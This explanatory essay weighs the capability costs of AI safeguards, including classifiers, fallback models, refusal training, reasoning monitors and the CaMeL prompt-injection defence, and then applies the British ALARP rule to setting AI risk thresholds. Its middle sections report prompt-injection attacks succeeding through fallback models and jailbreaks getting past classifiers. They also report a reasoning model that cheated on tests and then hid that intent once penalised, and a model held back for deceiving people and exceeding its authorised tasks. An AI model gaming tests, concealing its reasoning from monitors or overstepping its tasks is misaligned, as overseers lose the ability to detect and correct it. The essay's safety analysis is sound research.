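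The cybersecurity safeguards in version 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives, according to paddo's account of the launch. This was partly because the classifiers improved and partly because Anthropic began letting everyone use Fable to look for flaws in source code, which attackers often don't have, while still blocking the same search in compiled programs. A developer that reports fewer blocks should separate these two causes, because a more permissive rule might reduce protection, while a more accurate classifier doesn't. Even after the update, Fable's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

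Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes the two as the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that Fable scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, and Mythos scored 75.3%. This 0.7-point gap is not directly comparable with the earlier gap of 5.1 points, because the benchmarks are different and scientific work may never have triggered the classifiers as often. With version 5.1, scores on the scientific tasks had standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. If version 5.2 is similar, the safeguards could easily be lowering the score by several points, or not at all.

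Benchmarks also don't measure some of the burdens of safeguards. Anthropic charges the same for Fable and Mythos, so the computing that the classifiers use doesn't appear as a separate item on anyone's bill. In the month before the June launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards. It also began requiring customers to let it keep their traffic for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests. A law firm with strict rules about client data might care more about that requirement than about a five-point loss on a benchmark.

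### When the fallback is easier to attack

The replacement used in a fallback may also be less safe in some other way, which a test of task success would miss. This happened with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read.

In the coding tests for version 5.1, all the successful attacks came through answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, and none through Fable's own answers. Most of the successful attacks in a browser test also came through a fallback. On a broader benchmark, however, attacks rarely succeeded, and they did so about equally often against Fable and its replacement. Prompt-injection detectors greatly reduced successful attacks in the coding tests, and a stricter combination of protections stopped all of them in the browser test.

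paddo concludes that the safety mechanism is the weakest link in the product. That seems right for these coding tests, but they may exaggerate the difference between the two models. The classifiers chose which model received each request, so the requests that Opus answered were different from those Fable answered, and probably looked more dangerous. The company that built the coding attacks had also developed them against earlier Claude models, which could make them more effective against an older fallback. A fairer test would send the same attacks to both models with the classifiers switched off.

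The fallback also made Fable with its safeguards slightly less aligned than Mythos in Anthropic's automated tests, because the older models answered some requests that the newer one would have refused. The older models are less able to help with anything dangerous, so a more willing fallback isn't necessarily more harmful. Still, a developer has to test the whole system that customers use, because measuring only the main model would miss both effects.

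### Making the classifiers cheaper

Anthropic based the design of these classifiers on its research on *Constitutional Classifiers*. A language model turns a written list of what is and isn't allowed into thousands of example conversations, and the classifiers learn from those. When the rules change, developers can generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop a dangerous answer partway through. On 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the safeguards of a Claude model, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers needed 23.7% more computing. They also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations,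 which could have been chance.

The test prompts were artificial, and determined people were better at getting past the safeguards. In a public demonstration, four participants passed all eight levels. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden questions.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the extra computing to about 1% and refusals on real traffic to 0.05%. The first version judged answers without the question, so an attacker could ask for a dangerous chemical under a code name and get an answer that looked innocent by itself. The new version fixes this by judging the question and answer together. Doing this for every exchange would have taken a lot of computing, so the researchers split the job into two stages. Fable's three-step process for cybersecurity begins with the same two stages.

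The first stage is cheap because its probe reuses calculations that the model has already made to write its answer. Only exchanges that look suspicious go on to the second, more expensive classifier. The cost of checking is then:

total checking cost = cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the expensive check

Suppose the first check adds 0.1% to the model's computing, and the second would add 23.7% if it read everything. If the first check sends 4% of the traffic to the second, together they add 0.1% + 0.04 × 23.7%, or about 1%.

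The arrangement also reduces refusals. A mistake in the first stage wastes some computing, but the user doesn't notice it unless the second stage makes the same mistake. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second blocks 1% of those, 0.05% of harmless exchanges end in a refusal. The first stage can therefore flag exchanges on weaker evidence.

The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags. If each stage catches 99% of the dangerous exchanges that reach it, the two together catch about 98%. An attacker who finds a wording that the first stage misses, which uses less compute, doesn't have to get past the second. In 1,700 hours of attempts to break the new system, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, though we can't tell much from the number of hours about how skilled or well equipped the next attacker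 will be.

Fable fell back in up to 5% of sessions, even though Anthropic's research had already got refusals down to 0.05%. Most of the difference probably comes from the subject matter. The research dealt with a narrow range of questions about weapons, while Fable's classifiers covered nearly all of biology and much of computer security. The 5% is also a share of sessions, while the 0.05% is a share of exchanges. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, about 1% of 20-exchange sessions will have at least one. In this example, a developer could make the same safeguard look about 20 times less intrusive by counting exchanges instead of sessions.

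### Training a reasoning model to refuse

Classifiers don't change the model itself, so a developer can remove them and get the full capability back. Safety training changes the model's weights and, if done carelessly, can damage abilities unrelated to safety.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Safety Tax*. They took an open 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason step by step and trained copies of it on one of two sets of safety examples. In the SafeChain set, the model reasons about a request before it answers. In the other set, it thinks very briefly about a harmful request and then refuses. The table shows the percentage of problems each version solved and the percentage of harmful requests it answered harmfully.

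| Safety training | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Other mathematics (MATH-500) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Direct refusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning scores by 30.9 points. SafeChain lowered them by 7.1 points but left about half of the harmful answers. The difference is probably because the short refusals trained the model to reason less on every task, including mathematics.

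The averages are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there amounts to three problems. The drop after direct refusal is much too large for the small number of problems to explain, because the model's score on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, fell by almost half.

Later work improved safety with smaller losses in reasoning. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of reasoning about written safety rules. Safety scores improved by 40% on average, and reasoning fell by only 1.1%. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tried to reduce the damage to the models' weights by training only a small set of additional weights and keeping the rest fixed. The models learned to refuse about as well as with ordinary training and kept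 their reasoning ability.

The 30.9-point loss came from one crude recipe and doesn't show how much safety training reduces capability in general. The results with smaller losses are also limited, because they come from fairly small open models and standard sets of harmful questions. A method that causes almost no loss in those tests might cause more once a developer also trains the model to resist people who keep rewording their requests.

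### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check that reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested such a monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A reasoning model worked on programming tasks and sometimes cheated, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

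The researchers then penalised the model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. It kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Keeping the reasoning useful for detecting cheating therefore means giving up an obvious way to improve the model's behaviour. It can also mean showing users a cleaned-up summary, because a developer that can't train the raw reasoning to be polite or harmless may not want to publish it.

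Safeguards can also require more computing. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, compared models in 24 test environments and found that models that reasoned at greater length were usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that thinks briefly with an equally capable smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model would be easier to monitor but would use more computing in total, which the researchers call a monitorability tax.

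The size of the tax depends on which two models the developer compares. If the smaller model cost a third as much per word but wrote five times as many words to reach the same result, it would be 67% more expensive to run. If it needed only three times as many words, the tax would be zero. The monitor's own computing adds to the cost (roughly 20% in OpenAI's internal monitoring).

### Agents that resist hidden instructions

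The detectors that protect Fable from prompt injection make an attack less likely to succeed. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tries to make certain attacks impossible by changing how the agent works.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the person named in some meeting notes. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do, so a sentence hidden in them can change its plan. CaMeL separates the planning from the reading:

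1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address, send the report.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It can't use any tools.
3. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before it sends anything, it checks a security rule, such as whether the recipient is allowed to see the report.

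A hidden instruction can still make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a new step to the program. If the address belongs to an outsider, the rule should stop the report from being sent.

On AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place. An unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used a median of 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. (Tokens are the pieces of text by which developers charge for a model.) A developer can combine the two costs by comparing the price of a completed task:

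relative cost per completed task = relative cost per attempt × success rate without protection ÷ success rate with protection

Using 2.8 as the cost per attempt gives 2.8 × 84 ÷ 77, or about 3.1 times. This is a rough estimate, because a company can't calculate its total bill from the median.

Tripling the cost of an agent that compares hotels would be hard to justify just to prevent a bad recommendation. CaMeL might not prevent one, because a hotel's web page can still mislead the model that summarises it, as long as the summary leads to no forbidden action. For an agent that can make bank transfers, CaMeL's guarantee covers the most damaging kind of attack. But someone still has to write good security rules, and users who get too many approval requests may start to approve them without reading them.

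### Waiting as a cost

A developer can also delay a model until it is safer. No benchmark will show the cost of a delay, because users keep the capabilities they already had. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

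Anthropic made the opposite choice with biology in June. It released Fable with nearly all biology requests blocked and narrowed the safeguards later, rather than holding the model back for the weeks or months it thought it would need to make its classifiers more accurate.

The formula for fallbacks shows why releasing a model before better safeguards are ready can be attractive. Suppose a new model completes 60% of customers' tasks, the old one completes 50%, and better safeguards are eight weeks away. Waiting loses 10 percentage points for those eight weeks. Releasing the new model immediately and sending 10% of average tasks to the old one loses 1 point. The biologist whose requests all go to the old model has to wait either way, but everyone else gets the new model eight weeks earlier.

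Early release also gives attackers eight weeks to work on breaking the safeguards, so the saving is only worthwhile if the safeguards are strong enough from the start. Early release wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem, because a tendency to deceive or exceed instructions can appear in any task. A classifier can send questions about viruses to another model, but it can't block this tendency by topic. The developer has to retrain the model, restrict what it can do across all tasks, or wait.

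The losses from a delay are also hard to separate from the effects of ordinary development. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived about a month after GPT-6.1's planned date, but it may be a better model than GPT-6.1 would have been, and the retraining may have improved more than its safety. Counting the whole month as a safety tax would probably overstate the loss.

### Costs side by side

Each figure in the table below compares results with and without the mitigation, or before and after it, except where the table gives only a rate. The figures within a row are a reasonable guide to the tradeoff under those conditions. Ranking the rows by these figures would be a mistake, because a point on Terminal-Bench isn't worth the same as a point on a mathematics test, and converting either into a percentage of computing requires knowing how much a customer would pay for that point.

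Even the two rows for Constitutional Classifiers are not directly comparable, because the 0.38 is an increase in refusals and the 0.05% is a rate. Their protection figures also come from different kinds of test. One uses artificial prompts to measure how often known types of attack work, and the other counts hours of expert effort to measure how hard it is to find a new one.

| Mitigation | Cost | Protection gained | Test conditions |
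|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1's safeguards | 5.1 points of task success | Reduces ability in cybersecurity to about the level of Opus 4.8 | Same model with and without safeguards, 66 command-line tasks, 10–15 runs each |
| Fable 5.2's safeguards | 0.7 points, probably within chance | Sends many risky requests to weaker models | Same model with and without safeguards, scientific research tasks |
| Fable 5's stricter July classifier | 19.3 points in debugging, 2 in connecting systems, about 0 in office work | Blocks one reported technique over 99% of the time | Mercor's tests before and after the change |
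| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% more computing, 0.38 points more refusals | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | 10,000 artificial attacks; refusals from 5,000 real conversations |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | About 1% more computing, 0.05% refusals | One serious weakness found, no universal jailbreak | 1,700 hours of expert attacks; refusals from real traffic |
| Direct refusal training | 30.9 points of reasoning | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% | One open 32-billion-parameter model, three reasoning tests |
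| SafeChain training | 7.1 points of reasoning | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8% | Same model and tests |
| Readable reasoning | Extra computing that varies with the models, and less freedom in training | Monitor caught 95% of cheating instead of 60% | Detection from programming tasks; computing cost from a separate study |
| CaMeL | 7 points of task success, 2.7–2.8 times the tokens | Blocks forbidden actions by design, if the rules are right | 97 simulated tasks, with and without protection |
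| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | About a month until the next version | Kept a model that failed alignment tests off the market | One decision, with no comparison |

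## Setting the threshold for accepting a cost

A developer that has measured how much capability a safeguard removes still has to decide whether the protection is worth the loss. In 1949 a British court gave mine owners a rule for such decisions, which now applies to employers generally. Employers must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means taking a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. AI developers can borrow most of this rule, but it works best when the probability and monetary value of the harm are known, and developers are often unsure of both.

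### A roadway in a coal mine

Part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a man named Edwards as he walked along it. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive, and Edwards's widow's claim reached the Court of Appeal.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith told owners to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner who leaves out a measure has to show a "gross disproportion" between the two, so a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice slightly outweighs the benefit, and the owner loses in a doubtful case. The court also held that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows. UKOPA's guidance for pipeline operators, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020),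 includes this passage.

According to an online encyclopedia's entry on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the deciding fact was that only some of the roadways needed support. The Board had not worked out which ones. If that is right, the Board lost because it had treated the cost of protecting every roadway as a reason not to protect the dangerous ones.

### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, added numbers to the rule. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, divides risks into three regions by one person's yearly chance of death:

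| Region | Yearly chance of death | What the employer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Keep reducing the risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Take any reasonably practicable measure, though regulators rarely press for more |

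There is a separate limit for large accidents. If one event at a major industrial site could kill 50 people or more, HSE considers the risk intolerable when the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits for individuals rarely matter in practice. Even in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), the death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 13,000. Most decisions fall in the middle region and depend on what "gross" means.

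No court has defined gross disproportion, and HSE has no formula for it. The usual starting point is HSE's 1987 evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. For risks to workers, a measure could cost up to three times its benefit before the disproportion was gross. For risks to the public, the factor was 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry in practice uses a factor of 10 at the upper limit and 1 at the lower.

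This makes the required spending rise faster than the risk. Suppose a factory exposes 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in a million chance of death each year, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so with a factor of 1 the factory would have to spend up to £10,000 a year to remove the risk. If each neighbour's chance of death were 100 times higher, at 1 in 10,000, there would be one expected death a year, and with a factor of 10 the factory would have to spend up to £10 million a year, 1,000 times as much.

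The factor to use between the two limits is highly debatable. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, linear interpolation gives a factor of 1.8, while interpolation on a logarithmic scale gives 5.5.

Employers can also argue about what to count as a cost. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* allows a company to include lost profit as well as equipment and training. If a power station would have shut down for maintenance anyway, the company may count only the extra days. Savings reduce the cost, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. An AI developer that delays a model should similarly count only the delay that the safeguard caused and subtract whatever it saves on dealing with incidents.

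Neither regulator lets a company decide by calculation alone. A company can't use a calculation to justify taking an intolerable risk or falling short of established good practice. For example, an AI company couldn't use one to defend sharing a single password among all its engineers.

### When the rule asks for too much

The Taskforce, which the British government set up to modernise nuclear regulation, calls ALARP a "ratchet" that can require ever-lower risks for negligible benefit. The Taskforce's best example is a radiation target for people near nuclear sites. Regulators arrived at 0.02 millisieverts a year by dividing the broadly acceptable risk, 1 in a million a year, by the estimated chance of a fatal cancer, 5% per sievert. The average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medicine, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08.

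ONR uses this figure to decide when inspectors should stop pressing for improvements, but companies treat it as a goal. One reactor designer added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Regulators also lowered some of these targets in 2006 because average doses had fallen, although their estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

A critical report was convenient for the government, which wants to build more reactors, but this arithmetic is easy to check. If an AI developer defines a level of risk at which it stops adding safeguards, it should expect its staff to start treating that level as the minimum.

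The Taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality. It cited a Supreme Court judgment in which Lord Mance called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The law firm Burges Salmon identifies the case as *Quantum v Baker* in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. In March 2026, the UK government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry. The definition matters most for the worst risks. If it amounted to a factor of 1 for every risk, the factory with one expected death a year would have to spend up to £1 million instead of £10 million.

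### A decision rule

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, expresses the test as a ratio. A measure is not worth taking if its costs divided by its benefits exceed the disproportion factor. For a mitigation that makes an accident less likely, this means:

adopt it if reduction in probability × loss × disproportion factor > cost

Suppose a developer supplies an AI agent that reroutes electricity when a power line fails. The worst plausible accident is a regional blackout that would do £500 million of damage, and the developer puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 a year. The developer could add a separate monitor and require an engineer to approve large changes, which would prevent 90% of these blackouts and cost £2 million a year.

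The mitigation reduces the yearly probability by 0.0009, so it prevents an expected loss of 0.0009 × £500 million = £450,000 a year. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but with a factor of 10, the developer should accept a cost of up to £4.5 million a year.

But nobody has run such agents for a thousand years to measure the 1 in 1,000 figure, so the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

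| Yearly chance of a blackout without the mitigation | Expected loss prevented | Highest acceptable cost, factor of 2 | Highest acceptable cost, factor of 10 | Adopt at £2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £4.5 million | £9 million | £45 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | £450,000 | £900,000 | £4.5 million | Only with a factor of 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £45,000 | £90,000 | £450,000 | No |

The uncertainty grows if the developer follows British practice and uses a higher factor for higher risks. With a factor of 2 in the bottom row and 10 in the top one, the highest acceptable cost ranges from £90,000 to £45 million, so a 100-fold disagreement about the probability leads to a 500-fold difference in the acceptable cost.

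It is easier to calculate the probability at which the decision changes:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × disproportion factor × share of accidents prevented)

With a factor of 10, the threshold is £2 million ÷ (£500 million × 10 × 0.9), or about 1 in 2,250 a year. The developer's engineers only have to decide whether they can show that a blackout is less likely than that, without agreeing on how likely it is. If they can't, the developer adopts the mitigation under the *Edwards* rule.

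The mitigation might also do harm. If waiting for an engineer's approval caused £100,000 of damage a year from small local power cuts, the developer should subtract this from the £450,000 before applying the factor. The highest acceptable cost would fall to £3.5 million, which is still high enough to justify the mitigation.

Developers can also make a mitigation look too expensive by pointing out how soon the model will be replaced. If the monitor costs £3 million to build and a new model will replace the current one in six months, a developer might claim that the benefits from those six months must justify the whole cost. ONR accepts this kind of argument only when the end of a facility's life is irrevocably fixed. The next model will probably do the same job and need a similar monitor, so the developer should spread the cost over both models.

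### When the sorting goes wrong

The power company knows where its agent is working, but a developer that relies on a detector to pick out high-stakes tasks also has to accept capability losses on the tasks it flags by mistake.

Suppose that 1,000 of a million tasks are high-stakes and that treatment costs 100 times as much as an ordinary task. With perfect sorting, it would add 9.9% to the total cost. Now suppose the developer uses a detector that catches 90% of the high-stakes tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

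1. It catches 900 high-stakes tasks and misses 100.
2. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless tasks, which is 9,990.
3. The developer therefore treats 10,890 tasks. Each costs an extra 99 units, which adds 1,078,110 units to a bill of 1,000,000.

The added cost is about 108%, and a tenth of the high-stakes tasks still go untreated. The general formula is:

added cost = (high-stakes share × catch rate + harmless share × false-positive rate) × (cost multiple − 1)

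A developer that knows how much it can afford can solve this for the false-positive rate:

highest affordable false-positive rate = (affordable added cost ÷ (cost multiple − 1) − high-stakes share × catch rate) ÷ harmless share

| Affordable added cost | Highest false-positive rate | Harmless tasks per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011% | About 9,100 |
| 20% | 0.11% | About 890 |
| 50% | 0.42% | About 240 |

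To keep the added cost to 10%, the developer would have to cut false positives about 90-fold without missing any more high-stakes tasks. If the limit is below 8.9%, no detector with this catch rate can meet it, because treating the 900 real cases alone adds that much.

A cheaper treatment may be easier to find than a better detector. If a treated task costs 10 times as much as an ordinary one, the original detector adds only 9.8% to the total cost. The developer could also check flagged tasks again before treating them, as Anthropic does with its two-stage classifiers. Suppose the second check costs as much as five ordinary tasks, clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. With the original treatment, the added cost then falls to about 15%, but missed high-stakes tasks rise from 100 to 145.

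A scheme can be worth its cost even if the developer can't afford it. Suppose an ordinary task costs 10p, and each high-stakes task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a £10 million loss. If treatment removes 90% of that risk, it prevents £900 of expected loss per high-stakes task, or £810,000 across the 900 that the detector catches. The treatment costs about £108,000, so it is worth the money even with a factor of 1. But it doubles the developer's costs, and the people who would have suffered the losses may not be its customers.

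In this example, making the detector less sensitive to save money would be a mistake. If a new setting flagged 0.1% of harmless tasks and 70% of high-stakes ones, the added cost would fall to 17%. The developer would save about £91,000 but lose £180,000 of protection.

### Probabilities, capabilities or arguments

Few AI developers state the probability that the decision rule needs. They mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The main reason, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that modeling every way an AI system could cause harm would be extremely difficult, and recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios. It also proposes a good test for any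 threshold, which is that different evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed it. They are much more likely to agree that a model completed six of ten tasks than that it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk without expressing how likely or severe the harm is. Two identical models cross the same threshold even if one has a thousand vetted users and the other has a billion anonymous users. The threshold also doesn't help anyone decide whether a safeguard that lowers task success by five points is worth having, because that depends on how much harm the safeguard prevents.

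*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. It gave one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework used terms such as "severe harm" and "acceptable" without defining them. The evaluation notes that the developer operates with some risk tolerance whether or not it writes it down, though the developer is right that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

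The two kinds of threshold can work together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which might go like this:

1. A developer borrows HSE's limit for large accidents and accepts at most a 1 in 5,000 chance a year that its model enables a cyberattack that kills 50 people.
2. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, so each attempt can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success.
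3. Security experts judge that the chance would exceed this once a model could complete three of the five stages of a simulated attack.
4. The developer sets its capability threshold at three stages.

Evaluators then only have to count stages. The weak point is the experts' judgement in step 3. If the real chance of success at three stages is ten times higher than they think, the developer is accepting a risk of about 1 in 500. But outsiders can see the assumption and challenge it, which they can't do with a bare capability threshold. They could also challenge step 1, since HSE meant its limit for a single industrial site, while a leading AI model has users all over the world.

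A developer can also rely on an argument that its safeguards are good enough, like the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. ALARP is mostly a standard of this kind. ONR asks companies what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they shouldn't do it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers this approach promising for frontier AI, and describes the aim of risk assessment as building an argument, inside the company and outside it, that the system will be safe. An argument can include evidence that doesn't fit into a single probability, such as the reasons to expect a model that behaved well in tests to behave well elsewhere.

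How strong the argument has to be depends on who judges it. A nuclear company has to convince a regulator that can shut down its plant, whereas AI developers mostly judge their own arguments. Even with a regulator, producing the written case can become the goal. The UK government complains that nuclear safety cases are too detailed and are used as compliance tools.

A numerical limit records how much risk the developer is willing to accept, and staff act when a model reaches a capability threshold derived from that limit. A written argument is most useful when somebody wants an exception, because that person then has to explain why removing a safeguard is safe.

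Many developers also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that they choose different baselines. The riskiest model already on the market is a particularly bad one. If five developers release models in turn, each 10% riskier than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small increase even though the risk has grown by 61% overall. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI model, would avoid this.

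### Losses too large to price

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. The decision rule would then require every mitigation, whatever the sacrifice, and would rank one that barely reduces the risk as highly as one that greatly reduces it. The paper suggests ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a remedy, because it lets a company stop once further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This only works if the company judges disproportion without multiplying by an infinite loss.

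HSE sets a limit on risk before weighing costs against benefits. It believes that society finds some risks unacceptable, however unlikely, because the consequences are too extreme. As uncertainty grows, HSE moves towards stricter measures, especially if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations, and it considers a ban where the benefits can't justify the risk. The AI equivalent of a ban is keeping the model out of that setting. HSE also warns against treating a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none, which is tempting with a model that has been in use for only a few weeks.

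For losses that are enormous but finite, a developer can use the rule to work out how small the harm would have to be to justify rejecting a mitigation. Suppose it rejects a £10 million mitigation that would reduce the chance of a disaster by 1 in 100,000. Dividing the cost by the reduction gives £1 trillion. With a factor of 10, the rejection makes sense only if the disaster would do less than £100 billion of harm, which is equivalent to 100,000 deaths at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death. Executives who can't put a price on a pandemic can probably still say whether they expect it to kill more people than that.

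Comparing two mitigations for the same disaster doesn't require putting a price on the disaster. If both cost £10 million, and one reduces the disaster's probability by 1 in 100,000 while the other reduces it by 1 in 20,000, the second is five times better value.

### Costs that fall on other people

Under ALARP, a company weighs harm to anyone it might endanger against its own sacrifice, so a developer can't ignore a blackout just because the victims aren't its customers. But this comparison leaves out the losses of users, who bear much of the burden of AI safeguards. A classifier that blocks a biologist's harmless question may set the biologist back a week, even if the developer loses only a subscription. A developer that counted only its own losses could make its safeguards too strict.

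British nuclear regulation has the same problem. ONR believes the law doesn't let it consider whether a safety measure would delay low-carbon electricity. The Taskforce estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. The Taskforce wants the legal test to include whether a measure would prevent a "desirable activity". The government has promised to let ONR take account of climate, economic growth and national security.

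AI developers should count their users' losses too, but only losses they can measure. If a safeguard costs each of 5,000 researchers about £300 a year in lost time, the developer can add £1.5 million to its cost. A general claim that AI will cure diseases shouldn't count, because it could justify removing almost any safeguard. If a blocked answer would have helped a patient get treatment sooner, the loss is a harm to health, and the developer should subtract it from the safeguard's benefit, as with the local power cuts.

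A decision based only on total gains and losses could leave a few people with a very high risk. HSE's upper limits on risk prevent this, and they are ten times stricter for the public than for workers. A developer could similarly set a stricter risk limit for people who never chose to use its system than for customers who accepted the risk.

### Rivals who don't pay

ONR doesn't consider whether a company can afford a safety measure, and it holds small companies to the same standard as large ones. This policy is easier to accept when the law binds every competitor than when an AI developer follows it voluntarily.

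Since lost profit is a legitimate cost under ALARP, the developer might want to include the sales it loses to less careful rivals. But then the less its rivals spent on safety, the less it would have to spend itself. For society, most of the lost sales are simply somebody else's gain. What matters more is that the mitigation prevents less harm if the riskiest customers move to an unprotected product:

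effective reduction in probability = reduction without competition × (1 − share of the risk that moves to unprotected rivals)

In the blackout example with a factor of 10, the highest acceptable cost was £4.5 million. If half the risk moved to rivals, that limit would fall to £2.25 million, and the £2 million mitigation would still pass. The mitigation would fail if more than about 56% of the risk moved.

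Any developer can claim that its customers would leave, so this adjustment needs evidence, such as records of customers who left because of a similar safeguard. The developer should also check whether its rivals' products can do the same dangerous things. If they can't, not all the risk moves to a rival when customers do.

### Writing the threshold down

A written threshold needs five items. For the agent that reroutes electricity, they might look like this:

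| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent can cut power to more than 50,000 homes, and the developer can't show that the chance of a regional blackout is below 1 in 2,250 a year |
| Measure | A separate monitor checks every action, and an engineer approves any change that affects more than 50,000 homes |
| Maximum accepted cost | £4.5 million a year, including lost work for customers, from tests with and without the measure |
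| Decider | The head of safety, whose pay doesn't depend on sales of the agent |
| Review date | Every six months, and before any new model, tool or customer network |

The trigger should consist mostly of facts that two people can check independently. Here, the number of homes is easy to check but the probability isn't, so the developer should apply the measure whenever people disagree about the probability.

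The maximum acceptable capability loss needs a rule for safety measures that exceed it. Otherwise, staff may assume that they can run the agent without protection. If the risk without the measure is unacceptable, the developer has to find a measure that reduces capability less, give the agent less control or withdraw it. If the risk is tolerable, the person deciding can drop the measure but should record the calculation, including the result if the probability of harm were ten times higher.

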